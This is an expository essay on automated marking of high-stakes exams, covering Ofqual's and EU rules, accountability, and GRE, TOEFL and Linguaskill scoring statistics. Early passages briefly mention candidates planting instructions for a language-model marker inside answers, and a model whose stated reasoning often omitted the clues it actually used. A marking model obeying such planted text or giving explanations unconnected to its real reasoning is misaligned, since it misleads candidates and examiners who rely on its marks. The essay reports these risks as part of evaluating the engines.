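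Coaching also undermines the trials that testing organisations use to justify their engines. Williamson cites a 2012 ETS framework that warned that candidates are likely to write differently once they know an engine will mark them, and that researchers had largely ignored this. If an engine is trained and tested on essays written for human markers, the trial doesn't show how well it will mark essays written for an engine.

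Newer engines still have weak points, but different ones. Williamson reports research by Lottridge and colleagues in which engines built on BERT were more likely than older ones to overmark essays with shuffled words, off-topic essays and on-topic nonsense in complex language. If the engine is a general-purpose language model, a candidate could also write an instruction to it inside the answer, which an examiner would spot at once. Morley and Walland (2025), in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, treat such attacks as one of three main ethical problems with these engines, along with bias and the difficulty of explaining marks.

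### Ofqual's rule

In September 2023 Ofqual told all the awarding organisations it regulates, the bodies that set and mark qualifications in England, that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that those rules call for human judgement in marking decisions, and that it was taking a precautionary approach because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair.

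The requirement for human judgement comes from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a "person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Gateway, an awarding organisation, concludes that software cannot be an assessor, and it applies the rule to work marked by schools and colleges as well.

The definition is a weak argument because it sets out who may mark without explaining why. The precautionary argument is stronger, and evidence can change it. Williamson reports a 2024 study in which Johnson and Zhang asked GPT-4o, then a leading language model, to mark essays without giving it any examples. They concluded that the model could predict a writer's ethnicity better than the essay's mark. Better models and studies might remove that worry, but software would still not be a "person", so Ofqual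 would have to rewrite the rule to allow an engine to mark alone.

Ofqual's 2024 paper does not count computer marking as AI if human experts set the rules and the system cannot go beyond them, so a rule that gives a mark for "oxygen" is still allowed.

Ofqual has not decided how much human marking is enough. The 2023 letter barred AI as the "sole" marker, and Williamson's paper mostly uses the same word, but in one place she writes that AI as the "sole or primary marker" would not comply. The wording matters because if an engine marked every script and examiners re-marked one in ten, the engine would be the primary marker but arguably not the sole one. The definition of an assessor does not settle this, because it also covers a person who only reviews marking. Williamson calls the type and degree of human involvement a key regulatory question, and notes that a human second mark on every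 answer would use up much of the saving.

Ofqual replaced the policy paper on 16 July 2026. Its summary of the new version puts more weight on innovation and growth, but Ofqual said in its announcement, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, that the regulatory approach "remains the same". The industry welcomed the change of tone. The e-Assessment Association, a trade body, says in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that the challenge is no longer to decide whether AI has a place in assessment.

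### European law

The European Union's AI Act classes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" as high-risk, along with systems that determine admission to education. This clearly covers an engine that marks school examinations, and probably also a commercial English test that universities use for admission.

The AI Act requires developers of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules do not require an examiner to mark any particular answer. The Act would therefore allow an engine to mark a whole examination if competent people properly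 oversaw it, but Ofqual would not allow this.

One exception could matter for hybrid marking. A system on the high-risk list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only detects departures from earlier human decisions and does not replace or influence them without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. A check score like the GRE's might qualify, but a contributory score would not. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and lawyers could dispute whether marking an essay counts as profiling.

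These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. For systems that evaluate learning outcomes, they now start on 2 December 2027.

Data protection law already applies to exam marking. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest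 the decision. European regulators say in their guidance that the human involvement must be meaningful, so a person who routinely approves the machine's output does not count.

In a 2023 judgment against the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an English score that comes only from an engine could be an automated decision if a university rejects everyone below a cut-off. This weakens a testing organisation's possible defence that it only reports a score and the university makes the decision.

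The United Kingdom has since relaxed its data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions in most cases, if people can find out about them, challenge them and get a human to intervene. The strict rule on marking in England therefore now comes from the examinations regulator rather than from data protection law.

### Who answers for a mark?

Candidates who dispute a mark want somebody to explain it. Morley and Walland imagine an examiner supervising a language model during a live examination. The examiner sees that the model has wrongly marked "seed" scripts, which have known correct marks and which the board has mixed in with the others. But the examiner cannot find out why, so nobody knows which other scripts have the same problem.

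Morley and Walland argue that a supervisor can ask a human examiner to explain a doubtful mark. Examiners also annotate scripts to show where an answer meets the mark scheme. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but it may have little to do with how the model arrived at the mark. They cite a test in which Anthropic slipped clues into questions and checked whether its model's written reasoning mentioned the clues it had used. On one set of questions, it did so only about 30 per cent of the time. Models have changed considerably since that test in 2025, but a more fluent explanation would not necessarily be more accurate.

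Some reply that examiners are black boxes too. Nobody can inspect an examiner's brain, and people often give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own reasons. Zerilli and colleagues, in a 2019 paper that Williamson discusses, argue that neural networks are opaque but not substantially more so than people, and that critics hold the networks to an "unrealistically high standard".

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure answered this argument in 2021. Maclure argued that it compares a machine with one isolated mind, while societies make important decisions through institutions that exist to correct individual failings. A judge may be biased, but rules of procedure, published reasons and appeals can help correct for this. Williamson sees a clear parallel with examiners, whose employers train them and standardise and monitor their marking. Morley and Walland make much the same point, describing a chain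 of accountability from the single examiner to the public regulator.

Maclure's reply refutes the claim that people and engines are equally opaque, but it does not rule out using an engine in such an institution. A board can test an engine with seed scripts, monitor its marks and hear appeals against them, and the engine in Morley and Walland's own example was tested with seed scripts. Morley and Walland also write for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which employs examiners, and they compare the engine with human marking that is working well.

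The engines' defenders are right that human marking is inconsistent, but the better argument for keeping examiners is that some of this inconsistency averages out. Williamson cites ETS guidelines that distinguish the quirks of individual examiners from the systematic differences there may be between an engine and all examiners. An examiner who is harsh about spelling affects one batch of scripts, and a candidate who sits several papers will probably be marked by other examiners too. An engine with the same fault marks everybody's papers and penalises the same candidates every time. This is a good reason to have examiners re-mark a random sample, even if the engine is more accurate on average.

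Universities in England and Wales also have a legal reason to be careful. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) explains that the independent body that hears students' complaints cannot consider matters of academic judgement. That protection assumes that an expert formed a view of the work. A student may dispute who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact. If a lecturer only signs off a model's proposed mark, the university may find it harder to show that there was any academic judgement to protect. This concerns marking inside universities, not public examinations, but anyone who relies on a human signature faces the same difficulty.

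### The opposition of writing teachers

The most organised resistance came from American teachers of writing. The main professional association of college writing teachers had declared its opposition to machine marking before 2013. In March 2013, a petition called on testing organisations to stop using engines to mark student essays in high-stakes tests. In April 2013, the National Council of Teachers of English approved a position statement headed "Machine Scoring Fails the Test" (NCTE (2013)).

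In the comments under a 2013 article about the petition in Teaching and Learning in Higher Ed, a critic cited Perelman's attack on a study by Mark Shermis, who had found that engines performed about as well as examiners. A defender of engines answered that the field was moving fast, and that judging it by old studies was like judging genome sequencing in 2001 by what scientists knew in 1995. The defender has turned out to be right about the technology. But many of the teachers' objections did not depend on how good the software was. They believed that students write differently, and learn less about writing, if nobody is going to read the result. Bennett and Zhang, who worked for a company that sold an engine, raised the same concern when they asked how knowing that the audience cannot understand affects a writer.

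In Australia, teachers helped to stop machine marking of the writing test in NAPLAN, the national school assessment, before it began. The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union, commissioned reports on the test from Perelman. By January 2018 the country's education ministers had overruled the federal minister and dropped the plan.

In England, many examiners are practising teachers who mark in the summer and take what they learn back to the classroom. Williamson warns that schools could lose this expertise if examiners were replaced. Replacing them would also leave examination boards with no one to take over if an engine failed in the middle of the marking season. She adds that an engine trained to copy examiners captures their judgement at one moment, whereas teachers' ideas of good work in a subject change over the years.

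Boards could pay teachers to practise marking as professional development, but Williamson doubts that schools and governments would keep funding it once nobody needed the marks. Nobody can test this forecast while England still relies on its examiners. But if she is right, keeping a small group of senior examiners to check a marking engine would not prevent the loss to schools, because schools benefit from the large number of ordinary teachers who mark each year.

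## How are a human mark and a machine mark combined into one score?

When an examiner and an engine have both marked an essay, the testing organisation has two marks but must report one score. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, published in 2012 by Williamson, Xi and Breyer of ETS, gives guidelines for using an engine alongside human marking in high-stakes tests. (This is David Williamson, not Joanna Williamson, who wrote Ofqual's paper.) The engine's mark can serve as a check score, or it can be combined with the human mark in an equally weighted average or a weighted composite.

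### The three rules

With a check score, as in the GRE procedure of 2014, the organisation uses the engine's mark only to decide whether to call in a second examiner, and does not include it in the result. The organisation calls one in when the human and machine marks differ by more than a set amount, called the tolerance.

With an equally weighted average, the organisation adds the examiner's mark to the engine's and halves the sum. With a weighted composite, it multiplies each mark by a weight and adds the results, and the weights add up to 1. Under both rules, the engine's mark is a contributory score. The organisation can also set a tolerance and send a response to a second examiner if the two marks differ by more than that.

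As an illustration, suppose that the examiner gives an essay 4 and the engine gives it 5.

| Rule | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check score, one-point tolerance | The marks are close enough, so the examiner's mark stands | 4 |
| Check score, half-point tolerance | A second examiner gives 4 or 5, and the two human marks are averaged | 4.0 or 4.5 |
| Equally weighted average | (4 + 5) ÷ 2 | 4.5 |
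| Composite, 0.6 to the examiner | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 | 4.4 |

The second examiner could also give a 3, which would bring the result down to 3.5. In this example, the candidate would score highest under the average and could score lowest under the strict check, though the essay and its first two marks are the same under every method. On a half-point scale like the GRE's, the composite score of 4.4 would round to 4.5.

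### What each rule assumes about the engine

The check score method requires the least of the engine. The engine's marks must be good enough to expose a careless examiner, but it can ignore wit and argument without doing much harm, because only the examiner's mark counts. However, the organisation assumes that the examiner is right whenever the two marks agree. If the examiner and the engine are both too generous to long essays, they will agree on too high a mark for a long, bad one, and no second examiner will see it.

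An equal average treats the engine as another examiner. It assumes that the engine marks on the same scale as a person, that its errors are about as large, and that they have nothing to do with the person's errors. A weighted composite drops the assumption of equal errors. Let σₕ² be the average squared error of the examiner's marks and σₑ² that of the engine's, and let *w* be the examiner's weight. If the errors are unrelated, the average squared error of the composite is

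*w*²σₕ² + (1 − *w*)²σₑ²

and it is smallest when *w* = σₑ² ÷ (σₕ² + σₑ²). A weight of 0.6 is therefore the best choice if the engine's average squared error is one and a half times the examiner's. In that case the composite's typical error is 77 per cent of a lone examiner's. Equal weights would give 79 per cent, so the exact weights hardly matter. A second examiner as good as the first would give 71 per cent.

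The formula covers only errors that vary at random from essay to essay. An engine may also mark a whole group of candidates too high or too low. If it marks one group 0.45 points too high, an equal average raises that group's scores by about 0.22 points and the 0.6 composite raises them by 0.18. Choosing the weights only to reduce random error could make this group error larger, because engines are very consistent and would get a large weight.

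### Why the GRE began with a check score

The figure of 0.45 comes from the GRE. Before ETS brought e-rater into the test in 2008, its researchers asked whether the engine could replace one of the two examiners who read each essay. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects the studies behind the decision. The main one, *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012), used more than 750,000 essays from September 2006 to September 2007, each with two human marks. The essays answered 113 "issue" questions, which ask for a view on a general claim, and 139 "argument" questions, which ask for a critique of somebody else's reasoning.

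The engine's marks had to have a correlation and a quadratic weighted kappa of at least .70 with examiners' marks. This version of kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the two sets of marks to the average squared difference expected by chance. Neither figure could be more than .10 below the same figure for two examiners. The engine's average mark had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the examiners' average, or 0.10 for any group of candidates. In their framework, Williamson, Xi and Breyer also wanted evidence that the engine suits the purpose of the test, that its marks relate properly to independent measures, and that they hold up across tasks and test forms.

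E-rater passed across all the questions combined. On issue essays, it correlated with an examiner more highly than a second examiner did, by .06 on average. The argument questions were harder. ETS preferred a generic version of the engine, with one formula for every question, because it was easier to run and maintain. That version fell below .70 on 13 of the 139 argument questions and broke the limit on average marks on 37 of them. An engine can therefore pass overall and still misjudge the candidates who get certain questions.

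The differences between groups of candidates were more serious. In the first evaluation, e-rater's marks for issue essays written in China were up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than examiners' marks, and its marks for African American candidates' argument essays were up to 0.18 lower. A later study of issue essays from 2009 and 2010 found a similar gap for China but only a small one for African American candidates.

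| Candidates | Examiners' average | E-rater's average | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
| Tested in India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.07 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.03 |

Taiwan's figures make it unlikely that the Chinese language is the cause of the gap. The researchers suspected coaching schools in mainland China that have students memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text. Examiners are trained to mark such text down as off topic, but the engine could not detect it. The gap was smaller on argument essays, where memorised passages are harder to fit in, which supports this explanation but does not prove it. Essays from China were also longer than average and scored higher for vocabulary and organisation, although they contained more language errors. After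 expert examiners re-marked some of the essays with the worst disagreements from the groups concerned, the researchers concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, gave too much weight to length and sometimes gave too little to content.

ETS therefore decided against averaging and adopted the check score, with a tolerance of half a point instead of the full point it had allowed between two examiners. At half a point, no group's final scores differed enough to raise concern. E-rater's marks have decimals, so a half-point tolerance in effect requires its rounded mark to equal the examiner's.

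With such a tight tolerance, ETS expected about 41 per cent of issue essays and 47 per cent of argument essays to need a second examiner. In Brent Bridgeman's earlier trial, only about 15 per cent of essays had needed one, probably because the tolerance was wider. ETS also had e-rater flag essays that it was not fit to mark, such as those that were repetitive or off topic. These flags caught 96 per cent of the issue essays and 93 per cent of the argument essays that examiners had scored zero.

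The simulated scores were about as good as the old ones by the available measures. They correlated with undergraduate grades at .22, against .20 for scores from two or more examiners, and with the GRE's verbal section at .62, the same as the old scores. These correlations are weak evidence about any one group, but they show that ETS could drop more than half of the second readings without measurably harming the scores as a whole.

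### How the settlement of disagreements changes the score

The tolerance determines which errors can be corrected. In an invented example, a group of essays all deserve a 3. Examiners give 60 per cent of them a 3, 20 per cent a 2 and 20 per cent a 4, so their marks are right on average. The engine is biased and gives every essay a 4. When an essay goes to a second examiner, the organisation averages the two human marks and drops the engine's.

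| Tolerance | Essays sent to a second examiner | Average score with a check score | Average score with an equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 80% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| One point | 20% | 3.1 | 3.4 |

With a half-point tolerance, the engine's one-point bias almost disappears under either rule, because most essays end up with two human marks. With a one-point tolerance, the remaining bias is still only 0.1 points if the engine's mark is used as a check score, but 0.4 points if it is averaged with the human mark. A contributory score therefore needs a tight tolerance to limit bias, which requires many of the human readings that the engine was supposed to save.

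The last 0.1 comes from how the check selects essays. The examiners' mistaken 4s agree with the engine's score and stand, but their mistaken 2s disagree with it, so a second examiner usually raises them. Candidates whom the engine overrates keep marks that are too high and have marks that are too low checked again, and the reverse happens to candidates whom it underrates. So a check score can pass on some bias even though people gave every mark in the final score. For the GRE, ETS found the effect too small to raise concern for any group.

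Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) showed the same mechanism in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, where they deliberately biased the engine to imitate the effect of training it on less able candidates. Under the check score, the need for adjudication rose by between 5 and 8 per cent, and the writing scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than before. Agreement improved because a worse engine's marks disagree with human marks more often, and each disagreement adds another human mark. ETS would need more examiner time to make up for the engine's fault, but candidates would hardly notice it.

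The comparison reverses if the engine is unbiased. If it gave all the invented essays the 3 they deserve, a check with a one-point tolerance would leave all the examiners' mistaken 2s and 4s in place, whereas averaging would turn them into 2.5s and 3.5s, halving the errors. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether the organisation is more worried about erratic examiners or about an engine that marks certain people wrongly.

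The score also depends on how disagreements between markers are resolved. When a GRE essay needed a third examiner under the old all-human system, ETS averaged the two closest marks. If the first two examiners gave 2 and 4 and the third gave 4, the candidate got a 4. Averaging all three marks would have given 3.3. ETS's method assumes that the outlying mark is a blunder, whereas averaging all three assumes that the examiner who gave a 2 may have noticed something. The second assumption is more reasonable on a question where good judges really do differ, though it lets a real blunder lower the score. Under PTE's rule, a senior examiner decides the final mark, so the score depends on one person's judgement.

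A low rate of disagreement therefore means little unless the tolerance is known. Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025), in *Operational validation evidence for the LANGUAGECERT automated writing scoring system*, report that only about 1.5 per cent of marks on each writing task of an English test broke the examination body's limits for quality assurance. ETS's 41 per cent sounds far worse, but it came from a half-point tolerance.

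### The GRE's move towards a contributory score

Bridgeman's trial had already favoured counting the engine's mark. But it evaluated each method by comparing candidates' scores with their scores at another sitting, on the same kind of essay marked in the same way, and that comparison mainly rewards consistency.

An earlier ETS study, summarised by Wendler and Bridgeman, used evidence from outside the test. Donald Powers and colleagues had about 1,700 prospective graduate students from 26 American colleges and universities write two GRE essays each. Trained examiners also marked two pieces of writing from each student's undergraduate courses, and the students reported their grades in courses with a lot of writing.

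| Who marked the GRE essays | Correlation with marks for course writing | Correlation with grades in writing courses |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner | .31 | .29 |
| E-rater | .24 | .27 |
| One examiner and e-rater | .33 | .33 |
| Two examiners | .38 | .34 |
| Two examiners and e-rater | .36 | .34 |

Adding e-rater to a lone examiner helped, but adding a second examiner helped more, and adding e-rater to two examiners did not help. The differences are small, and the study used an early version of the engine that gave few very high or very low marks. The study still suggests that Bridgeman's comparison made the engine look better than it was. Two examiners may notice something in an essay that carries over to a student's coursework, and an engine may fail to measure it even if its marks are consistent.

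Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, compared six ways of calculating the score, using six samples of essays from live tests and special studies. They argued for dropping the check score and instead combining human and machine marks, both on each essay and in the section score. ETS later appears to have adopted the idea. According to the test-preparation firm PrepScholar, if the examiner and e-rater "closely agree", the candidate gets the average of their marks. Otherwise a second examiner reads the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human marks.

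That description dates from when candidates still wrote two essays. ETS cut the test to a single issue essay on 22 September 2023. The *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) states that evaluation of the essay includes "receiving a score from the e-rater® scoring engine", but gives no tolerance or weights. The wording fits a contributory score better than a check score, so the GRE in 2026 most likely averages an examiner's mark with e-rater's when the two are close. The rule also matters more now, because a half-point difference on the essay moves the section score by half a point, up from a quarter of a point when there were two essays.

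Memorised text is still a concern, but ETS now deals with it partly through measures separate from the mark. Trained analysts at ETS check all GRE essays with software that detects similar essays. ETS has also written more focused questions, such as ones about an argument's unstated assumptions, to discourage general memorised answers.

Some of the uncertainty in a GRE writing score has little to do with how the marks are combined. ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement* gives a reliability of .77 for the writing section, based on people who took the test more than once between July 2022 and June 2025. The standard error is 0.40 points, so about 95 per cent of candidates score within 0.8 points of their "true" score. ETS adds that the two ratings agree about 97 per cent of the time, but does not define agreement. It is very unlikely to mean exact agreement between a person and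 the engine, because their marks once differed by more than half a point on 41 per cent of issue essays. If the figure is right, most of the remaining error must arise because people write better on some days and some topics than on others. A second essay would reduce that error, which no formula for combining two marks on one essay can do.

### TOEFL essays and recorded speech

ETS began counting e-rater's marks on TOEFL essays in 2009. When the engine and the first examiner disagreed, a second examiner settled the disagreement, according to *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* (2021). Yigal Attali, Brent Bridgeman and Catherine Trapani tested the engine on 205,566 TOEFL opinion essays. Two examiners' marks correlated at .70, while an examiner's marks and a generic e-rater's correlated at .76. On GRE issue essays the figures were .74 and .79.

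The researchers also tried adding two measures of content, which compare the essay's vocabulary with that of high- and low-scoring essays on the same question. On TOEFL this raised the correlation only from .76 to .77. They concluded that examiners themselves gave content little weight in these essays. If they are right, this is an uncomfortable finding for a test that keeps examiners to judge content. But comparing vocabulary is a crude way to measure content, and with a better measure they might have found a stronger effect.

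TOEFL's speaking section followed ten years later. Two examiners marked each recording until 1 August 2019, when ETS's SpeechRater engine replaced one of them, as TOEFL Resources reported at the time. The remaining examiner judged the answer as a whole, including its content and meaning, so the two marks partly measured the same things.

*Complementary strengths?* (Davis and Papageorgiou, 2021) tested a way to divide the marking of TOEFL speaking answers between people and a machine. The idea was that a machine measures specific features of language consistently, while people are better at judging broader qualities. Examiners gave each answer separate marks for delivery, language use and topic development. The machine, SpeechRater, marked only delivery and language use, because it had no measure of topic development. The researchers then combined the human and machine marks in different mixtures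 and compared the reliability of these composite scores with that of the usual single human mark for the whole answer.

The abstract reprinted in My Speaking Score's *Humans vs Machines in TOEFL Speaking Scoring* shows that all the composites were at least as reliable as the single human mark. This was probably because each composite rested on several marks instead of one. The composite built only from human marks was the most reliable, and reliability fell steadily as machine marks replaced human ones. So splitting the judgement into parts improved reliability, and handing parts to the engine lost some of that gain. Sharing the marking with an engine may still be worthwhile if examiners are scarce, since giving one mark is quicker than giving three. But it does not save listening time, because somebody has to hear the whole answer to judge the topic. The study measured reliability, so it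 leaves open whether an engine's mark for delivery is fairer to speakers with strong accents.

ETS has since changed its approach. The redesigned TOEFL of 21 January 2026 has more and shorter tasks, such as writing an email or repeating a sentence. *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (ETS, 2026) states that ETS's own AI engine marks both speaking and writing. Examiners' marks train the engine, and examiners "provide oversight". An earlier ETS document, quoted by TOEFL Resources and apparently about the same test, described examiners reviewing a sample of machine-marked answers. An examiner therefore no longer marks every TOEFL answer, and a candidate's score may contain no human mark. The teacher FAQ does not give the size of the sample or explain how ETS chooses it.

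## When the machine marks first, how are answers chosen for examiners?

When an engine marks first, the testing organisation has to decide which answers an examiner should also see, and its choice determines which of the engine's mistakes anyone notices. ETS doesn't face this decision on the GRE, because an examiner reads every essay. Pearson chooses mainly by question type, and has examiners judge the content of every answer to seven kinds of PTE question. Cambridge's English examinations organisation built a system that chooses answer by answer, using signals from the engine. Sending selected answers from the engine to an examiner is called routing, and Cambridge has described its method for one test in unusual detail.

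### Linguaskill's five rules

Universities and employers use Linguaskill, Cambridge's online English test, to place students and assess staff. *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test* (Xu, Brenchley and colleagues, 2020) describes the speaking module as it stood that year. Candidates spoke to a computer in five equally weighted tasks, such as reading sentences aloud and giving a one-minute presentation. Within 48 hours, Linguaskill reported one of six levels, from "below A1" to "C1 or above". These levels are based on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a scale of language ability from A1 for beginners to C2.

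After speech recognition, the engine measured features such as fluency and variety of vocabulary, and its "grader", trained on examiners' marks, turned these into a mark from 0 to 6. Cambridge assumed that the mark would be reliable only if the answer resembled those the grader had learned from. An answer might differ from them if the sound was bad, the candidate tried to trick the software, or the training sample included few speakers like the candidate. The system therefore sent an answer to an examiner if any of five rules applied.

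| Signal from the engine | Rule | Problem it targets |
|---|---|---|
| "Assessment Quality", the grader's uncertainty about its mark | Too low | Answers unlike the training sample |
| "Language Quality", the recogniser's confidence in its transcript | Too low | Wrong transcripts, and candidates not speaking English |
| "Audio Quality", from loudness range, distortion and noise | Too low | Recordings too poor to transcribe |
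| The mark itself | Below a lower limit | Unreliable marks at the bottom of the scale |
| The mark itself | Above an upper limit | Unreliable marks at the top |

Any one rule is enough to send an answer to an examiner, so the share sent can grow quickly as rules are added. If five unrelated rules each flagged a fifth of the answers, together they would send about two-thirds of them to examiners.

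Cambridge tested the Language Quality rule on 284 recordings, 19 of which contained speech that was not English, and a suitable cut-off caught all 19. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small. A rule that missed one such recording in seven on average would still catch all 19 about one time in twenty. Xu and colleagues also do not say how many people speaking ordinary English fell below the cut-off and so would have gone to an examiner too.

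The two limits on the mark exist because the engine marked strong speakers too harshly and weak ones too leniently. IntelliMetric's marks on the GMAT bunched towards the middle in the same way, and one likely cause is that engines are trained on few examples from the ends of the scale. In the 9,286 tests Cambridge used to evaluate the engine, examiners placed about 6 per cent of candidates at A1 or below and 10 per cent at C1 or above. Xu's point about humour and wordplay may also explain some of the harshness at the top.

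The lower and upper limits only partly solve this problem, because they apply to the engine's mark, and the engine marks strong speakers too low. If it gives a C1 speaker a mark in the middle of B2, that mark falls below the upper limit, and the answer reaches an examiner only if it triggers one of the three quality rules. Likewise, a beginner whom the engine overrates can get a mark above the lower limit, and the answer may never reach an examiner.

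Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing L2 English speaking using automated scoring technology*, compared the engine's marks with examiners' "fair average" marks, which are averages adjusted for how severe each examiner is. The engine was very consistent and slightly more lenient than the examiners, particularly towards weak speakers. For a university or employer that requires a minimum level, leniency is more worrying than severity because it lets through people whose English is not good enough. The study also confirmed that the Language Quality score helps to predict when the engine's mark is unreliable.

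They used a helpful measure called "limits of agreement", the range within which about 95 per cent of the differences between two markers fall. The Linguaskill engine had a root mean square error of 0.64 points. If its errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the limits would be about 1.25 points either side of zero, or roughly a whole CEFR level in each direction.

### How Cambridge set the thresholds

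Each rule needs a threshold, such as a Language Quality score below 0.9. Cambridge set the thresholds using the 9,286 tests, which examiners had also marked. The candidates resembled those who took the live test, and their most common first languages were Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese. Cambridge first measured the engine alone, then the engine with routing.

| | Engine alone | Engine with routing |
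|---|---|---|
| Same CEFR level as the examiners | 56.8% | 95.6% |
| Same or neighbouring level | 96.6% | 100% |
| Root mean square error, in points | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The engine's marks were not good enough to release unchecked. Cambridge required would-be Linguaskill examiners to put at least 80 per cent of their marks within half a point of an approved mark. If the engine's errors followed a bell curve, its error of 0.64 would put only about 57 per cent of its marks that close to the examiners'. The gap is wide, although the comparison is loose because an approved mark is an average over several experienced examiners and is more dependable than an ordinary mark.

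Cambridge then had to define the errors that routing should catch. It counted a test as mismarked if the engine and the examiners were more than one level apart, which was true of 3.4 per cent of tests. This excluded the 39.8 per cent on which they were exactly one level apart, although one level matters to a candidate who needs B2 for a course and gets B1. Some of these differences are due to the examiners, since two people will also often put a borderline speaker on different sides of a boundary. But Cambridge tuned its rules to catch only the larger differences, which made up about one in thirteen of all disagreements about the level.

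Recall is the share of the mismarked tests that the rules flag, and precision is the share of flagged tests that really were mismarked. Loosening the rules normally raises recall and lowers precision. Suppose that 34 tests in 1,000 are mismarked:

| Rules | Flagged | Of which mismarked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 20 | 59% | 20% |
| Loose | 700 | 33 | 97% | 5% |

The strict rules cost less but release 14 bad marks. The loose rules release only one, but examiners have to mark seven times as many tests. Which is better depends on how much a bad mark harms the candidate compared with what an hour of marking costs the organisation, a judgement that statistics can't settle.

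Cambridge chose high recall, saying it wanted to keep unreliable marks from reaching candidates. It found the thresholds by exhaustive search, trying every combination and keeping the best. If each of the five rules had about a hundred possible thresholds, there would be about ten billion combinations. For each combination, a computer can work out which tests the rules would have flagged and how many of those were mismarked.

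Cambridge describes its search as "constrained". Xu and colleagues do not specify the constraint, but it was presumably a limit on the share of tests that examiners would have to mark, because without one the search could reach a recall of 1 by flagging every test. They also do not mention checking the chosen thresholds on a separate set of tests. Only about 316 of the 9,286 tests were mismarked, so the search fitted its five thresholds to a fairly small number of cases, and recall would probably be a little lower on new candidates.

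### How many tests went to examiners?

The thresholds that Cambridge first adopted had a recall of 0.96, but examiners had to mark what Xu and colleagues call "a large proportion" of the tests. They give no figure for that proportion or for precision, but their other figures allow a rough calculation.

When a test goes to an examiner, the examiner's mark replaces the engine's. If researchers then compare the final marks with the examiners' marks, the routed tests agree perfectly, because they are comparing the examiner's mark with itself. Let *f* be the share of tests routed to examiners, and let *a* be the exact agreement on the tests whose engine marks Cambridge released. The total agreement is then

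0.956 = *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*

The error of the released marks can be calculated the same way. Routed tests have an error of zero, so the overall error of 0.16 comes entirely from the released marks. Their error must therefore be 0.16 ÷ √(1 − *f*), where *f* is the routed share. Each value of *a* thus implies a routed share and an error for the released marks.

| Exact agreement on released marks (*a*) | Share routed to examiners (*f*) | Error on released marks |
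|---|---|---|
| 56.8%, as for all tests | 90% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 85% | 0.42 |
| 80% | 78% | 0.34 |
| 90% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 95% | 12% | 0.17 |

These shares are calculated, not Cambridge's own figures. The top row is too pessimistic because it assumes that the rules were useless at finding the engine's better marks. The bottom rows are too optimistic because examiners don't agree with each other that closely. In a Cambridge trial, five examiners each marked the same 60 candidates, and the reliability of a single examiner's mark for the whole test was .91. Given how widely Linguaskill candidates' levels vary, that implies a typical error of about 0.3 points in one examiner's mark. Even a perfect engine would then differ from a single examiner by about 0.3 points, and the released marks could have an error that large only if examiners marked at least 70 per cent of the tests. If the comparison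 marks came from several examiners, they would contain less error and the minimum would be lower. Examiners most likely marked 70 to 90 per cent of the tests.

The 95.6 per cent reported by Xu and colleagues most likely counts the routed tests as agreements, though they do not say so explicitly. If it covered the released marks alone, the engine would differ from the examiners by an implausibly small 0.16 points, about half the error in one examiner's own mark.

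The improvement from 56.8 to 95.6 per cent mostly reflects how much work examiners did, and does not show that the engine became accurate on the answers it kept. With 70 to 90 per cent of tests routed, the precision would be about 4 to 5 per cent, so for each test that the engine had mismarked by more than a level, examiners marked at least twenty others. Some of that extra marking was useful, since many of the others were one level out. But sending 90 per cent of tests to examiners at random would also catch about 90 per cent of the mismarked ones. If the true share routed was near the top of the range, the five rules did little better than random selection would have.

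The recall and agreement figures are also not quite consistent. A recall of 0.96 means that the rules missed about 13 of the 316 mismarked tests. If the engine's mark was more than one level out on those 13, agreement within one level would be 99.9 per cent, not 100. The report may have rounded the figure. Or Cambridge may have used a slightly different definition of mismarking for the search, since Xu and colleagues describe the engine's and examiners' scores there as more than a level apart "on the scoring scale". Raw marks of 3.1 and 4.4 could be more than a level's width apart and still fall in neighbouring levels, so under that definition the 13 missed tests could all be within one level.

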